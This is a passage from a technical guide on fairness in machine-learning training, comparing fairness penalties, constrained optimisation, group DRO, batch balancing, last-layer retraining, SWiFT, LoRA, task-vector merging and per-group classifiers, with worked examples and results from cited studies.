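In CelebA's training images, 2% of men and 24% of women are blond. Suppose a model misses half of the blond men and a tenth of the blond women. The formula divides the misses by the number of all men and all women, so it compares 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010 with 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.024. The penalty would therefore fall if the model missed even more blond men. The right denominators are the numbers of blond men and blond women, which give miss rates of 0.50 and 0.10.

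### Equal scores can hide unequal decisions

Penalties on scores can also miss a gap between groups in the final decisions. Suppose a model accepts everyone with a raw score above zero. Group 0 has nine people at −1 and one at 9, while group 1 has five at −1 and five at 1. The table shows how the penalty changes when a sigmoid function, σ, first maps each raw score to a value between 0 and 1.

| Quantity averaged | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
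|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ(score) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| σ(5 × score) | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Actual decisions | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

One extreme score in group 0 cancels out nine rejections. Yao and colleagues found that extreme scores made up 7.6% of cases in one census dataset and 5.1% in COMPAS, and almost all of them were positive predictions. They recommend passing scores through a steep sigmoid before computing the penalty. In their tests on three datasets, this gave smaller gaps than penalizing unbounded scores. If the sigmoid is too steep, however, scores far from the threshold have almost no gradient.

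If every sigmoid score is within γ of 0 or 1, a gap of ε in mean scores limits the gap in decisions to (ε + γ) / (1 − γ). (Yao and colleagues give a limit of ε/2 + γ, which is too low. As γ approaches zero, scores and decisions coincide, so the two gaps must be equal.)

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a penalty on raw scores can also miss a gap in decisions. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the difference in mean scores between groups, or the covariance between score and group, but it moves people across the threshold and can create a gap. They also trained classifiers of varying flexibility on 1,000 people from census data. For the most flexible classifiers, tightening the limit on the penalty had no effect on the real gap, because a flexible model can meet the limit by changing a few people's scores. Large neural networks are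 flexible too, so developers should measure the gap in decisions throughout training, at the threshold they will use.

### Use a fixed λ, a constraint or the worst group's loss

With a fixed λ, each training step updates the weights θ by

θ ← θ − τ × gradient of (task loss + λ × gap)

where τ is the step size. A value such as λ = 2 doesn't tell anyone how large the final gap will be. A constraint states the requirement directly: minimise the task loss while keeping the gap at or below a limit δ. A Lagrange multiplier, μ, then takes the place of λ and changes during training:

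θ ← θ − τ × gradient of (task loss + μ × gap)

μ ← max(0, μ + η × (gap − δ))

With η = 0.5, a limit of 0.02 and a gap of 0.10, μ rises by 0.04 at each step. μ keeps rising until the gap falls below the limit, then declines. An augmented Lagrangian also adds a multiple of the squared violation to the loss.

*Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) reports that a multiplier method reduced unfairness early in training on three datasets, with little loss of accuracy on one of them. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with a fixed penalty. They trained a small network to predict income from 17,917 census records from Oklahoma, with race as the sensitive attribute. The separation score, which is smaller when the groups' error rates are closer,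 was 0.155 on test data without any correction, 0.141 with a fixed penalty and 0.108 with a smoothed augmented Lagrangian. The overall error rates were 20.9%, 21.1% and 22.3%, so the Lagrangian model was fairer but less accurate.

In a second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status, the penalty and the constrained methods performed about equally well. The penalty needed more tuning, and results were sensitive to λ. Kliachkin and colleagues also note that no current algorithm is guaranteed to solve this kind of constrained problem for neural networks.

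Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest loss of any group. Sagawa and colleagues used it on the CelebA hair-colour task described earlier. It gives each group a weight q and repeats two updates:

q for each group ← q × exp(η × the group's loss), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

θ ← θ − τ × gradient of the weighted sum of group losses

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, one update with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60. The groups can be demographic groups or combinations of demographic group and label.

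Group DRO improves the worst-served group but may leave a gap. A penalty on the difference in losses can close the gap by making predictions worse for the better-off group. If that group makes up half the data, any penalty weight λ above 0.5 gives its loss a negative weight, so training increases its loss. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) describes the same effect, with training pushing the best- and worst-served groups in opposite directions. The section on measurement discusses gaps closed in this way.

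*FAST-CAD* (Sha, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a system for detecting strokes from video and sound, freezes two pretrained encoders and trains the layers after them with group DRO and an adversarial loss. The training uses 12 groups defined by age, gender and posture. The paper reports a 63% smaller fairness gap and an AUC of 92.5%. However, the 2,430 people in the main dataset were computer-generated, and the combined result doesn't show how much group DRO contributed.

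### Get enough examples into each batch

Training usually estimates the loss from a small batch of examples. This works well for the task loss but can fail for a fairness penalty. If a minority makes up 10% of the data, a batch of 128 has about 13 minority examples. If 30% of those are positive, the minority's true positive rate is estimated from only about four examples, and about one batch in 50 has no positive minority examples.

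The table assumes a true positive rate of 0.80 and gives the standard error of the minority's rate in one batch.

| Batch | Expected minority positives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 drawn at random | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 drawn at random | 31 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 drawn at random | 123 | 0.04 |
| 128 with 32 from each group-label cell | 32 | 0.07 |

These errors don't average out over many batches, because the penalty takes an absolute value. Even if the true gap is zero, random batches of 128 show an average gap of about 0.17 between the groups' true positive rates. Scores vary less than yes-or-no decisions, so the error in a score penalty is smaller, but it is still biased upwards. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that its own penalty has this kind of bias and corrects it with batches of random size. In a demographic parity penalty, the noise also pushes the model to give everyone similar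 scores, which lowers accuracy.

Larger batches are the simplest remedy. *fairret* (2023) compared one penalty's average over batches with its value on all 39,133 test examples. The two were close at batch sizes of about 1,024 and above, and the experiments used 4,096 to be safe. In *Dr. FERMI* (2023), most competing methods lost performance at batch sizes of 2 and 8. *FairGrad* (2022) found fair linear models at every batch size tried on CelebA, but still recommends larger batches because they made the results slightly less variable. A specially designed penalty can also help. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) proves that its algorithm converges at any batch size.

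**Balanced batches** draw more examples from small groups. For equalized odds, a developer can take equal numbers from each group-label cell. For demographic parity, each group must keep its real mix of labels, because changing the mix changes the acceptance rate. The task loss can still use ordinary random batches. Kliachkin and colleagues, for example, sampled equal numbers from each group only to estimate their constraints. *FairBatch* (2020) adjusts each group's share of the batch during training.

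Balancing doesn't create new data. If the dataset has 300 minority positives and each batch uses 32, each one reappears about every nine steps, so the model may memorise them.

**Running averages** combine estimates from several batches. For each cell, the developer updates

running mean ← 0.9 × running mean + 0.1 × batch mean

and uses the running means to decide the direction and size of the correction. This is about as precise as averaging 19 batches, or 73 minority positives in the example. The average includes scores from earlier versions of the model, so it lags behind when the weights change quickly.

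A Lagrange multiplier, μ, also accumulates information over many batches, but it can grow when it shouldn't if the constraint uses the absolute value of the gap. If the limit is 0.05 and noise alone produces an average absolute gap of 0.17, μ would keep rising even for a perfectly fair model. Using two constraints, one for a gap in each direction, lets positive and negative errors largely cancel.

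**A separate balanced set** lets the developer calculate the penalty on the same, larger sample each time. Yan and colleagues kept everyone in the smaller group and sampled the larger group to match its size and label proportions. Their set was at most a quarter the size of the original training data.

A model can meet a fairness limit in every batch and still exceed it overall. Suppose it accepts 80% of both groups in one batch and 20% of both in the next. If group 0 has 100 people in the first batch and 20 in the second, and group 1 has the reverse, the overall acceptance rates are 70% for group 0 and 30% for group 1. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that a model that meets the limit in every batch also meets it overall if every batch has the same group proportions. However, meeting a strict limit in every small batch may restrict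 the model more than necessary.

### Penalties that work only on training data

Better estimates don't help if the model memorises the examples used to compute them. Cherepanova and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the conditions.

| Penalty | Training gap | Validation gap (about 44,700 images) | Test gap (234 images) |
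|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds, calculated on the validation set | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

Even without a penalty, the network fitted the training images so well that there was almost no gap to penalise. Calculating the penalty on the validation set didn't help either. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a model less fair on new data, but that conclusion depends on a test set of 234 images, and the gaps hardly differed on the much larger validation set. The finding that the penalties brought little benefit is better supported.

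The equal-loss penalty reduced the test gap. For one condition, it cut the gap between men and women from 0.088 to 0.016 but increased the differences between age groups. An evaluation should therefore include sensitive attributes that the penalty doesn't cover.

Mao and colleagues found much more severe overfitting on CelebA's hair-colour task. They measured the fairness gap as the larger of the two differences in error rates between groups. When they trained the whole network with an equalized odds penalty, the gap was 0.000 on training images and 0.499 on test images. Training only the last layer, with the same kind of penalty and a balanced dataset, reduced the test gap to 0.107.

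They also tested transfer from ImageNet to two face-photo datasets, again training only the last layer. The target task was predicting hair colour in CelebA and age in UTKFace, with gender as the sensitive attribute in both.

| Last-layer training | CelebA test gap | CelebA weighted accuracy | UTKFace test gap | UTKFace weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.412 | 87.1% | 0.185 | 69.5% |
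| Penalty only | 0.302 | 86.7% | 0.197 | 68.7% |
| Balanced data only | 0.114 | 85.6% | 0.127 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.062 | 84.1% | 0.033 | 68.2% |

Balancing the data helped more than the penalty alone, and the two together worked best. One reason may be that the denominators in the printed formula cause no distortion when every combination of group and label has the same number of examples. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so the smaller gaps measured on it are uncertain.

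*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) confirms the problem in small networks. Laakom, Chen and colleagues trained the networks on COMPAS data with several fairness penalties. With every penalty, the fairness gap was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when training data were scarce. They also proved bounds on this difference. The bound for demographic parity is tightest when the groups are the same size, and the bound for equalized odds depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label.

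They therefore tested batches with equal numbers of men and women. With 2,500 training examples, balancing cut the demographic parity gap on test data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for a third. With 250 examples, the first penalty's gap fell only from 0.056 to 0.042. In Kliachkin and colleagues' experiment on marital status, the model trained with the fixed penalty met all five limits in training but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on test data.

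Neither of these studies used pretrained models, but Yan and colleagues fine-tuned biased medical image models with an equalized odds penalty and a small balanced dataset. They report better fairness and accuracy than nine other methods on six datasets from outside the original training distribution. Their method also limits how far each weight can move, so the overall results don't show how much the penalty alone helped.

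### Choose λ from a curve of accuracy against gap

No value of λ suits every task, so the developer needs to train models with several values. Mao and colleagues tried 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The developer should also include λ = 0 for comparison, and train with several random seeds at each value. The next step is to plot accuracy against the gap in decisions, on validation data held out from training that keep the target population's real proportions. The developer can then rule out any model that is both less accurate and less fair than another.

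Choosing among the remaining models requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Mao and colleagues chose settings by subtracting the gap from accuracy. By this measure, the CelebA transfer model with both corrections scores 0.841 − 0.062 = 0.779, and the one with balanced data alone scores 0.856 − 0.114 = 0.742. If the gap counted only a quarter as much, the model with balanced data alone would score slightly higher. It is clearer to set a maximum gap first and then choose the most accurate model that meets it.

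Like the audits described earlier, this curve is subject to sampling error, so a model that appears to meet the maximum gap may exceed it. Comparing many values of λ also makes it more likely that the best result is partly luck, so the chosen model needs a final check on separate test data.

For some models, a binary search over λ can replace the grid. Lohaus and colleagues removed the absolute value from the penalty, so that increasing λ gradually shifts the advantage from one group to the other. They proved that under certain conditions the demographic parity gap changes continuously with λ, so repeatedly halving the range of λ can find a value where the gap is close to zero. One condition is that the training problem has a single, well-defined minimum. Training a linear last layer with a penalty on large weights can satisfy this, but full fine-tuning generally doesn't.

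In simple models, a fairness penalty may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that a suitable λ improved its demographic parity measure by about 50% for roughly a 1% loss of accuracy. For larger models, saved checkpoints can reduce the retraining needed to plot the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Kenfack and colleagues found that checkpoints from a single pretraining run of FairTFM offered a wide range of trade-offs, whereas the conventional constrained models they compared needed retraining for each new setting.

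## Choose which weights to change

A developer who fine-tunes with a fairness penalty must also choose which weights to train. Changing more of them lets the model learn features that one group depends on. It also makes memorising the training examples easier, so the gap between groups may close on the training data but remain for new people.

### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it can build a feature that the source model lacks or remove one that it relies on too heavily. It also needs the most data and memory. Training computes a gradient for each weight, and the gradients alone take 130 GB for a language model with 70 billion parameters (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*).

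The main danger is overfitting, which was severe when Mao and colleagues trained the whole network on CelebA. It was milder on UTKFace, where the equalized odds gap was 0.002 in training and 0.141 on test images. That test result was only slightly better than the 0.152 they got by retraining only the last layer with no penalty.

A gap can also shrink because the model has stopped working. *TabTune* (2025), a software library for adapting tabular foundation models, reports that full fine-tuning cut one model's demographic parity gap from 0.29 to 0.055 while its accuracy fell to 46%. Methods that trained only a small share of the parameters mostly avoided such collapses, but the pattern of gaps changed little.

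### Last-layer retraining

The last layer of a classifier computes

score = w · φ(x) + b

where φ(x) is the representation of the input x. Last-layer retraining keeps φ fixed and trains only w and b. In the network that Mao and colleagues used, these are about 1,000 numbers out of 11 million. Because φ never changes, the developer can compute it once for each image and store it. It is then cheap to use the whole fine-tuning set in every training step, as they did, which avoids the noisy gap estimates that small batches give.

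Their CelebA results separate the effect of balancing the data from that of adding the penalty. The source network here had already learned hair colour from CelebA.

| Last-layer training | Test equalized odds gap | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.327 | 91.3% |
| Balanced data only | 0.207 | 90.8% |
| Penalty only | 0.153 | 90.1% |
| Both | 0.107 | 89.2% |

The penalty reduced the gap more than balancing did, whereas balancing reduced it more in the transfer from ImageNet. All four gaps are well below the 0.499 from full fine-tuning with a penalty, but the number of weights changed may not explain the whole difference, because the last-layer runs also used images from outside the source network's training set.

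Retraining the last layer can work only if the representation already contains what the task needs. To check this, Mao and colleagues took a network trained on the original, unbalanced photographs. Its accuracy was 94.6% on average but 26.8% in the worst group-label cell. They cut out the hair from 29,300 photographs, placed it on a grey background and retrained the last layer on 428 of these images, 107 from each cell. On the remaining images, accuracy in the worst cell was 86.3%. The network had learned the relevant features of hair, but its original last layer used them poorly. On whole photographs, which still contain cues to gender, the best last layer reached 80.3% in the worst cell.

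No choice of w and b can restore information that φ has discarded. Suppose a model learned to recognise a skin disease on light skin, and its features for dark-skinned patients have the same distribution whether they are sick or healthy. Any last layer will then flag sick and healthy dark-skinned patients at the same rate. To satisfy equalized odds, it would also have to flag sick and healthy light-skinned patients at the same rate, which would make the model useless for both groups. A separate threshold for each group wouldn't help, because the scores carry no information about disease in dark-skinned patients.

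A developer can check for missing features by retraining only the last layer on a small, balanced set of target examples. If one group's held-out accuracy stays low no matter how heavily its examples are weighted in training, the model may lack the features it needs for that group, in which case earlier layers need to change. Unreliable labels for that group could produce the same result.

Retraining an inner layer sometimes works better than retraining the last layer, even when the features exist. Mao and colleagues retrained different parts of the network on the same balanced CelebA images, with an equalized odds penalty. Retraining the first of the four inner blocks gave a fairness gap of 0.071 and a weighted accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 0.109 and 86.3% for the last layer. The fourth block gave a larger gap than the last layer, at 0.135. When the penalty targeted equal accuracy between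 groups instead, the last layer and the inner blocks had almost the same gap.

### Score each weight, as SWiFT does

SWiFT, the method of Yan and colleagues, lets most weights change but by different amounts. It first estimates how much each weight matters to accuracy and to bias. Importance to accuracy is the average squared gradient of the prediction loss with respect to that weight, and importance to bias is the same quantity for the equalized odds penalty. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 within each layer, SWiFT computes

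mask = tanh(importance to bias / importance to accuracy)

and multiplies the weight's gradient by this mask. A weight with importances of 0.6 to bias and 0.2 to accuracy has a mask of tanh(3) = 0.995, so it changes almost freely. One with importances of 0.1 and 0.5 has a mask of 0.20, so each gradient is a fifth of its usual size.

SWiFT then fine-tunes the model in two steps. It first keeps the last layer fixed and trains the other layers mainly on the fairness penalty. It then sets the last-layer weights with above-average mask values to zero and trains the whole last layer mainly for accuracy. It requires labels, group records and gradients for the whole network, but only about a tenth as many passes through the data as the original training.

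Yan and colleagues trained source models on one collection of skin lesion images and one of chest X-rays. They fine-tuned the models on held-out images from the same collections and tested them on six other collections, so the method used no target data. The table gives equalized odds gaps for one network design, ResNet-50. The first four rows cover skin lesions and the rest cover X-rays. "All weights" means full fine-tuning with balanced data and a penalty.

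| Test set and attribute | Source model | All weights | Last layer | SWiFT | AUC, source → SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | 0.159 | 0.123 | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.586 → 0.668 |
| DDI, skin tone | 0.113 | 0.128 | 0.088 | 0.064 | 0.601 → 0.625 |
| Atlas, gender | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.788 → 0.789 |
| PAD, gender | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.717 → 0.728 |
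| CheXpert, age | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.871 → 0.873 |
| NIH, age | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.785 → 0.792 |
| CheXpert, gender | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.871 → 0.880 |
| NIH, gender | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.785 → 0.791 |

SWiFT had the smallest gap, or tied for it, in every row without losing AUC, but many of the differences are small. On Fitzpatrick-17k, its lead over last-layer retraining was 0.017, while its result had a standard deviation of 0.026 between runs. The demographic parity gap between men and women on the NIH X-rays rose from 0.031 to 0.040. With a different network design, the age gap on CheXpert fell only from 0.048 to 0.042.

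Last-layer retraining lowered the AUC on Fitzpatrick-17k to 0.571, which is consistent with its inability to add features. Yan and colleagues also replaced the mask with random numbers to test whether the scores matter. The random mask gave a gap of 0.128 and an AUC of 0.615 on Fitzpatrick-17k, so SWiFT's benefit comes partly from the two-step training and partly from the scores.

Anyone who copies the method with Adam, a common optimiser, should apply the mask to each weight's step rather than to its gradient. Adam divides the step by the recent size of the weight's gradients, so a constant multiplier on the gradient largely cancels out. Yan and colleagues used Adam for the X-rays, so the mask may have had little effect there.

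### LoRA and the claim that low rank is fairer

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction to it. The adapted matrix is

W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which greatly reduces the memory needed for training. The developer can still add a fairness penalty. *FairLLaVA* (2026), for example, combines LoRA with a penalty on the demographic information in a vision-language model's internal features.

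The low rank itself might affect parity, and researchers have argued both that it helps and that it hurts. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, from December 2025, asserts that it helps because misleading features specific to one group would require a high-rank update, so LoRA favours diagnostic features that all groups share. Ding and colleagues began with the worry that it hurts, because earlier work had found that pruning, which also reduces a network's capacity, can hurt accuracy for small groups.

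The argument for low rank has a gap, because even a rank-1 correction can treat men and women differently. If some direction u in a layer's input x indicates a patient's sex, the correction vuᵀ adds v, scaled by u · x, to the layer's output.

The glaucoma experiment can't show which weights to change, because every fine-tuned model in it used LoRA. In its main result, counting small groups more heavily in training cut the accuracy gap between ethnic groups by 69%, from 3.80 to 1.17 percentage points. The percentages imply that the test set had 76 Hispanic patients, of whom the ordinary LoRA model diagnosed 43 correctly and the reweighted model 41. Hispanic patients had the highest accuracy to begin with, so the gap narrowed because the reweighted model misdiagnosed two more of them. Accuracy in the worst-served group stayed at 52.78%. Overall accuracy was about 53%, barely above chance, and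 each result came from a single run.

Ding and colleagues directly compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two image models and two language models, using tasks that included classifying faces and detecting hate speech. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance, so differences in accuracy did not distort the comparison. They found no consistent difference in fairness. With ViT-Base, the smaller image model, LoRA was less accurate at judging the age of Black people and had a larger equalized odds gap for Asian people when classifying gender. Both differences disappeared with the larger image model, Swin-v2-Large. For hate speech aimed at religious groups, the method that looked fairer depended on the language model.

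They also varied the rank. On gender classification, the gap hardly changed as the rank rose to 768, the full width of the model, where the rank no longer limits the update. If a low rank favoured parity, the gap should have widened. In a translation task, gender bias was also stable once the rank was high enough for good translations.

*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed effects. When DistilBERT, a small language model, was fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, LoRA's worst equalized odds gap was smaller than full fine-tuning's for gender (about 0.51 against 0.63) but larger for race (0.48 against 0.31). On face images, LoRA had a smaller demographic parity gap between races, but its accuracy was 65%, against 85% for full fine-tuning, so the smaller gap may only reflect a weaker model.

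The evidence doesn't support choosing LoRA for fairness. It is a reasonable way to save memory if the developer measures each group's results. For language models, the wording of the test also matters. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 answered "Yes" to more than 99% of 50,000 questions about a reviewer's gender, while the LoRA version answered "No" to 99%. Reversing the meaning of the options didn't change this pattern, so the answers reflected a bias toward a word rather than a gender.

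### Add and scale task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

v = fine-tuned weights − base weights

Adding v to the base weights reproduces the fine-tuned model, and adding half of it moves the model halfway there. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on each demographic group's data, then merged the results into one model for everyone:

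merged weights = base weights + c × (v₁ + v₂ + …)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.80 after fine-tuning on men's data and 0.40 after fine-tuning on women's. The task vectors' entries for this weight are +0.30 and −0.10. With c = 0.5 the merged weight is 0.60, the average of the two fine-tuned values, and with c = 1 it is 0.70.

This approach requires labels, group records and a full fine-tuning run for each group. After that, trying a new value of c takes only addition and a test on validation data. The approach could help parity because a small group's vector counts in full, whereas its few examples may have little influence on ordinary training. It could do harm if that vector comes from too little data or if two groups' vectors conflict.

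The table compares the merged models with ordinary full fine-tuning. Where the paper gives a 95% interval, the table shows its midpoint. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates. Both gaps in the table are for the worst case among the groups.

| Model, task and attribute | Accuracy, full → merged | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, toxic comments, gender | 94.7% → 94.0% | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.63 → 0.34 |
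| DistilBERT, toxic comments, race | 94.7% → 93.6% | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.31 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, toxic comments, gender | 88.5% → 81.5% | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| ViT-Base, age from faces, gender | 85.3% → 73.1% | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| ViT-Base, age from faces, race | 85.3% → 73.1% | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.23 → 0.20 |

DistilBERT became much fairer with little loss in performance, but the face model lost 12 points of accuracy, and Qwen got worse on both accuracy and equalized odds. In a hate speech test with Llama-2, merging improved fairness for five of seven gender groups and three of eight racial groups.

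For Llama-2 and gender, accuracy was highest at c = 0.2, where both gaps were relatively large. Above 0.3, the gaps shrank while accuracy stayed competitive. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues give a theorem to explain why the gap should shrink as c approaches 1, but the proof treats the merged model at c = 1 as the average of the groups' models. With seven groups, the average is at c = 1/7, or about 0.14. The theorem also assumes that the average model has no demographic parity gap, which fits poorly with the larger gaps near that value. Users therefore have to choose c from measurements.

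They also added a single group's vector to a model already fine-tuned on everyone. The vector for men steadily reduced both gaps between gender groups, and the one for Asian people did the same for race. The vector for Native Americans increased both gaps while accuracy hardly changed. Adding a disadvantaged group's vector therefore does not guarantee better parity.

### Keep the source model fixed and mix its predictions

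Some developers can't change the source model at all, because a supplier gives access only to its scores. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, combine those scores with the output of a second model:

combined score = m × source score + (1 − m) × simple score

The simple model uses only one or two features, chosen because a model built on them has a small gap in the training data. For predicting income, the only feature was years of education. The mixing weight m, between 0 and 1, can be the same for everyone or depend on a person's features. Training chooses m, and usually the simple model's parameters too, to minimise

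average difference from the source scores + λ × gap in mean scores

In another version, the developer supplies a fairer model that is already trained, and training sets only m. Both versions need group records for training but not for later predictions. The computation is small because the source model needs to score each example only once.

With a constant m, the gap in mean scores is a weighted average of the two models' gaps. If the source model's gap is 0.20 and the simple model's is 0.02 in the same direction, m = 0.5 gives a gap of 0.11. Reducing the gap to 0.05 would require lowering m to about 0.17, and one or two features would then determine most of the score.

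Zhao and Ng compared the mixture with other fairness corrections on four tabular datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. For 18 of the 32 competing results, at least one version of the mixture was at least as good on accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds, and better on at least one. This count is biased towards the mixture because they could use the test results to choose among several versions and six or seven values of λ. On COMPAS, with a random forest as the source model, the mixture did not beat any of the three alternatives by this standard.

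Each experiment used training and test data from the same dataset, so the experiments didn't test the method on a new population. The objective also rewards closeness to the source model's scores rather than accuracy. If the source model is wrong about people in the target domain, the combined model will tend to preserve its errors. However, the combined model is a fixed function of a person's features once training ends, so the earlier forecasts for unchanged models also apply to it.

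### Compare the options

With few target examples, last-layer retraining is a sensible first attempt because it takes little compute and quickly shows whether useful features are missing. If they are, the developer can try SWiFT, LoRA or retraining an inner block before full fine-tuning. Every method should start from the same source model and use the same target data, so that differences in parity come from the choice of weights.

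| Method | What changes | Data and computation | How it may help parity | How it may harm parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Most data and memory | Can add missing features and remove biased ones | Can memorise the examples used to measure the gap |
| Last-layer retraining | The final classifier | A small balanced set; very little computation | Gives neglected features more weight | Fails a group whose features are missing |
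| SWiFT | Most weights, by different amounts | A small balanced set; gradients for the whole network | Concentrates changes on weights tied to bias | Can improve one parity measure and worsen another |
| LoRA | Low-rank corrections to chosen matrices | Labelled target data; much less memory than full fine-tuning | No consistent effect from low rank | May underfit if the rank is too low |
| Merged task vectors | Every weight, by addition | Labelled data and a fine-tuning run for each group; cheap to rescale | Counts small groups' updates in full | Groups' updates can conflict, and accuracy can fall sharply |
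| Mixture with a simple model | No source weights | Source scores and group records; little computation | Moves scores towards a fairer model | Keeps source errors and may discard useful information |

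## Decide whether groups get their own parameters

The methods in the previous section all produce one set of weights for everyone. A developer can instead train some weights separately for each group, such as one set for women and another for men. This can help a group whose features relate to the label differently than other groups' features do, but each group's weights are trained on fewer examples.

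### When one shared model must serve a group worse

Suppose a certain scan result means a 70% chance of disease in group 0 and a 30% chance in group 1. A model that doesn't know the patient's group must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 20 points for each group, and any other estimate is worse for one of them. More data or a larger network can't remove this error, but using a separate model for each group could.

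*To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) calls this difference the benefit of splitting. It is the worst-served group's loss under the best group-blind model, minus the worst-served group's loss under the best separate models. It is 0.20 in the example. The paper proves that the benefit depends on how much the relationship between features and label differs between groups, and on how much the groups' features overlap.

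- If the link is the same in both groups, the benefit is zero, because one rule is right for everyone.
- If the link differs and the features have the same distribution in both groups, the benefit is half the average difference between the groups' true probabilities.
- If no combination of features occurs in both groups, the benefit is zero again, because a flexible model can tell the groups apart and learn a rule for each.

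The average loss over the whole population can hide the problem. If group 1 makes up 10% of the patients in the example, the group-blind model with the lowest average error estimates 70% for everyone. Its average error is only 4 points, but its error for group 1 is 40 points.

Telling a model each person's group may not be enough for it to predict well in every group. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes a feature that is positive for all qualified people and negative for all unqualified people in one group, with the signs reversed in the other. A linear model that receives the group as an input can raise or lower a whole group's scores, but it gives the feature the same weight in both groups, so it can't beat random guessing in both at once. A large decision tree or neural network that receives the group can learn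 both rules if it has enough examples from each group.

Wang and colleagues also show how to estimate the benefit of splitting when the loss is the larger of a group's false positive and false negative rates. The developer trains one classifier to predict the group from the features and one per group to predict the label, then uses their outputs to solve two small optimisation problems. The estimate relies on all three classifiers being accurate, which is a weakness when one group is small.

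### Train a classifier for each group and borrow data from the others

With unlimited data, using separate models for different groups never raises any group's average loss, but a small group's model may overfit when there is little data. Dwork and colleagues designed decoupled classifiers, one for each group, to deal with this.

The method first trains several candidate classifiers for each group, which accept different numbers of people. It then tries every combination of one candidate per group and keeps the combination with the lowest joint loss, a score the developer defines from both errors and differences between groups. In this example, two groups of equal size have two candidates each, and the joint loss is the average error plus the demographic parity gap.

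| Acceptance rates, group 0 and group 1 | Average error | Demographic parity gap | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.190 |
| 20% and 40% | 0.085 | 0.20 | 0.285 |
| 30% and 30% | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 30% and 40% | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.195 |

The method chooses the third pair. It is guaranteed to find the best combination on the training data only if extra errors never lower the joint loss when acceptance rates are fixed. A strong penalty on the equal opportunity gap breaks this condition, because extra errors in the better-served group can shrink the gap.

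To help small groups, the method also trains each group's classifier on the other groups' data, at a reduced weight. For group k it minimises

own examples × own average loss + θ × other examples × others' average loss

where θ = 0 ignores the other groups and θ = 1 treats everyone alike. With 100 examples from the group, 2,000 from elsewhere and θ = 0.05, the outside data counts as much as the group's own.

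The best θ depends on how similarly the groups rank the candidate classifiers. Let Δ be the most by which the advantage of one classifier over another can differ between two groups. The error bound that Dwork and colleagues derive favours ignoring outside data only once the group has at least

(2 / Δ²) × log(2 × number of classifiers / δ)

examples, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,100 examples for Δ = 0.1 and 530 for Δ = 0.2. These are worst-case figures, so in their own experiments they chose θ by cross-validation.

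Those experiments used linear regression on 45 public datasets, with an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of a sensitive attribute. Decoupling reduced the loss on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. On several datasets, a single model that included the group as an input did much better than separate models trained without the borrowed data.

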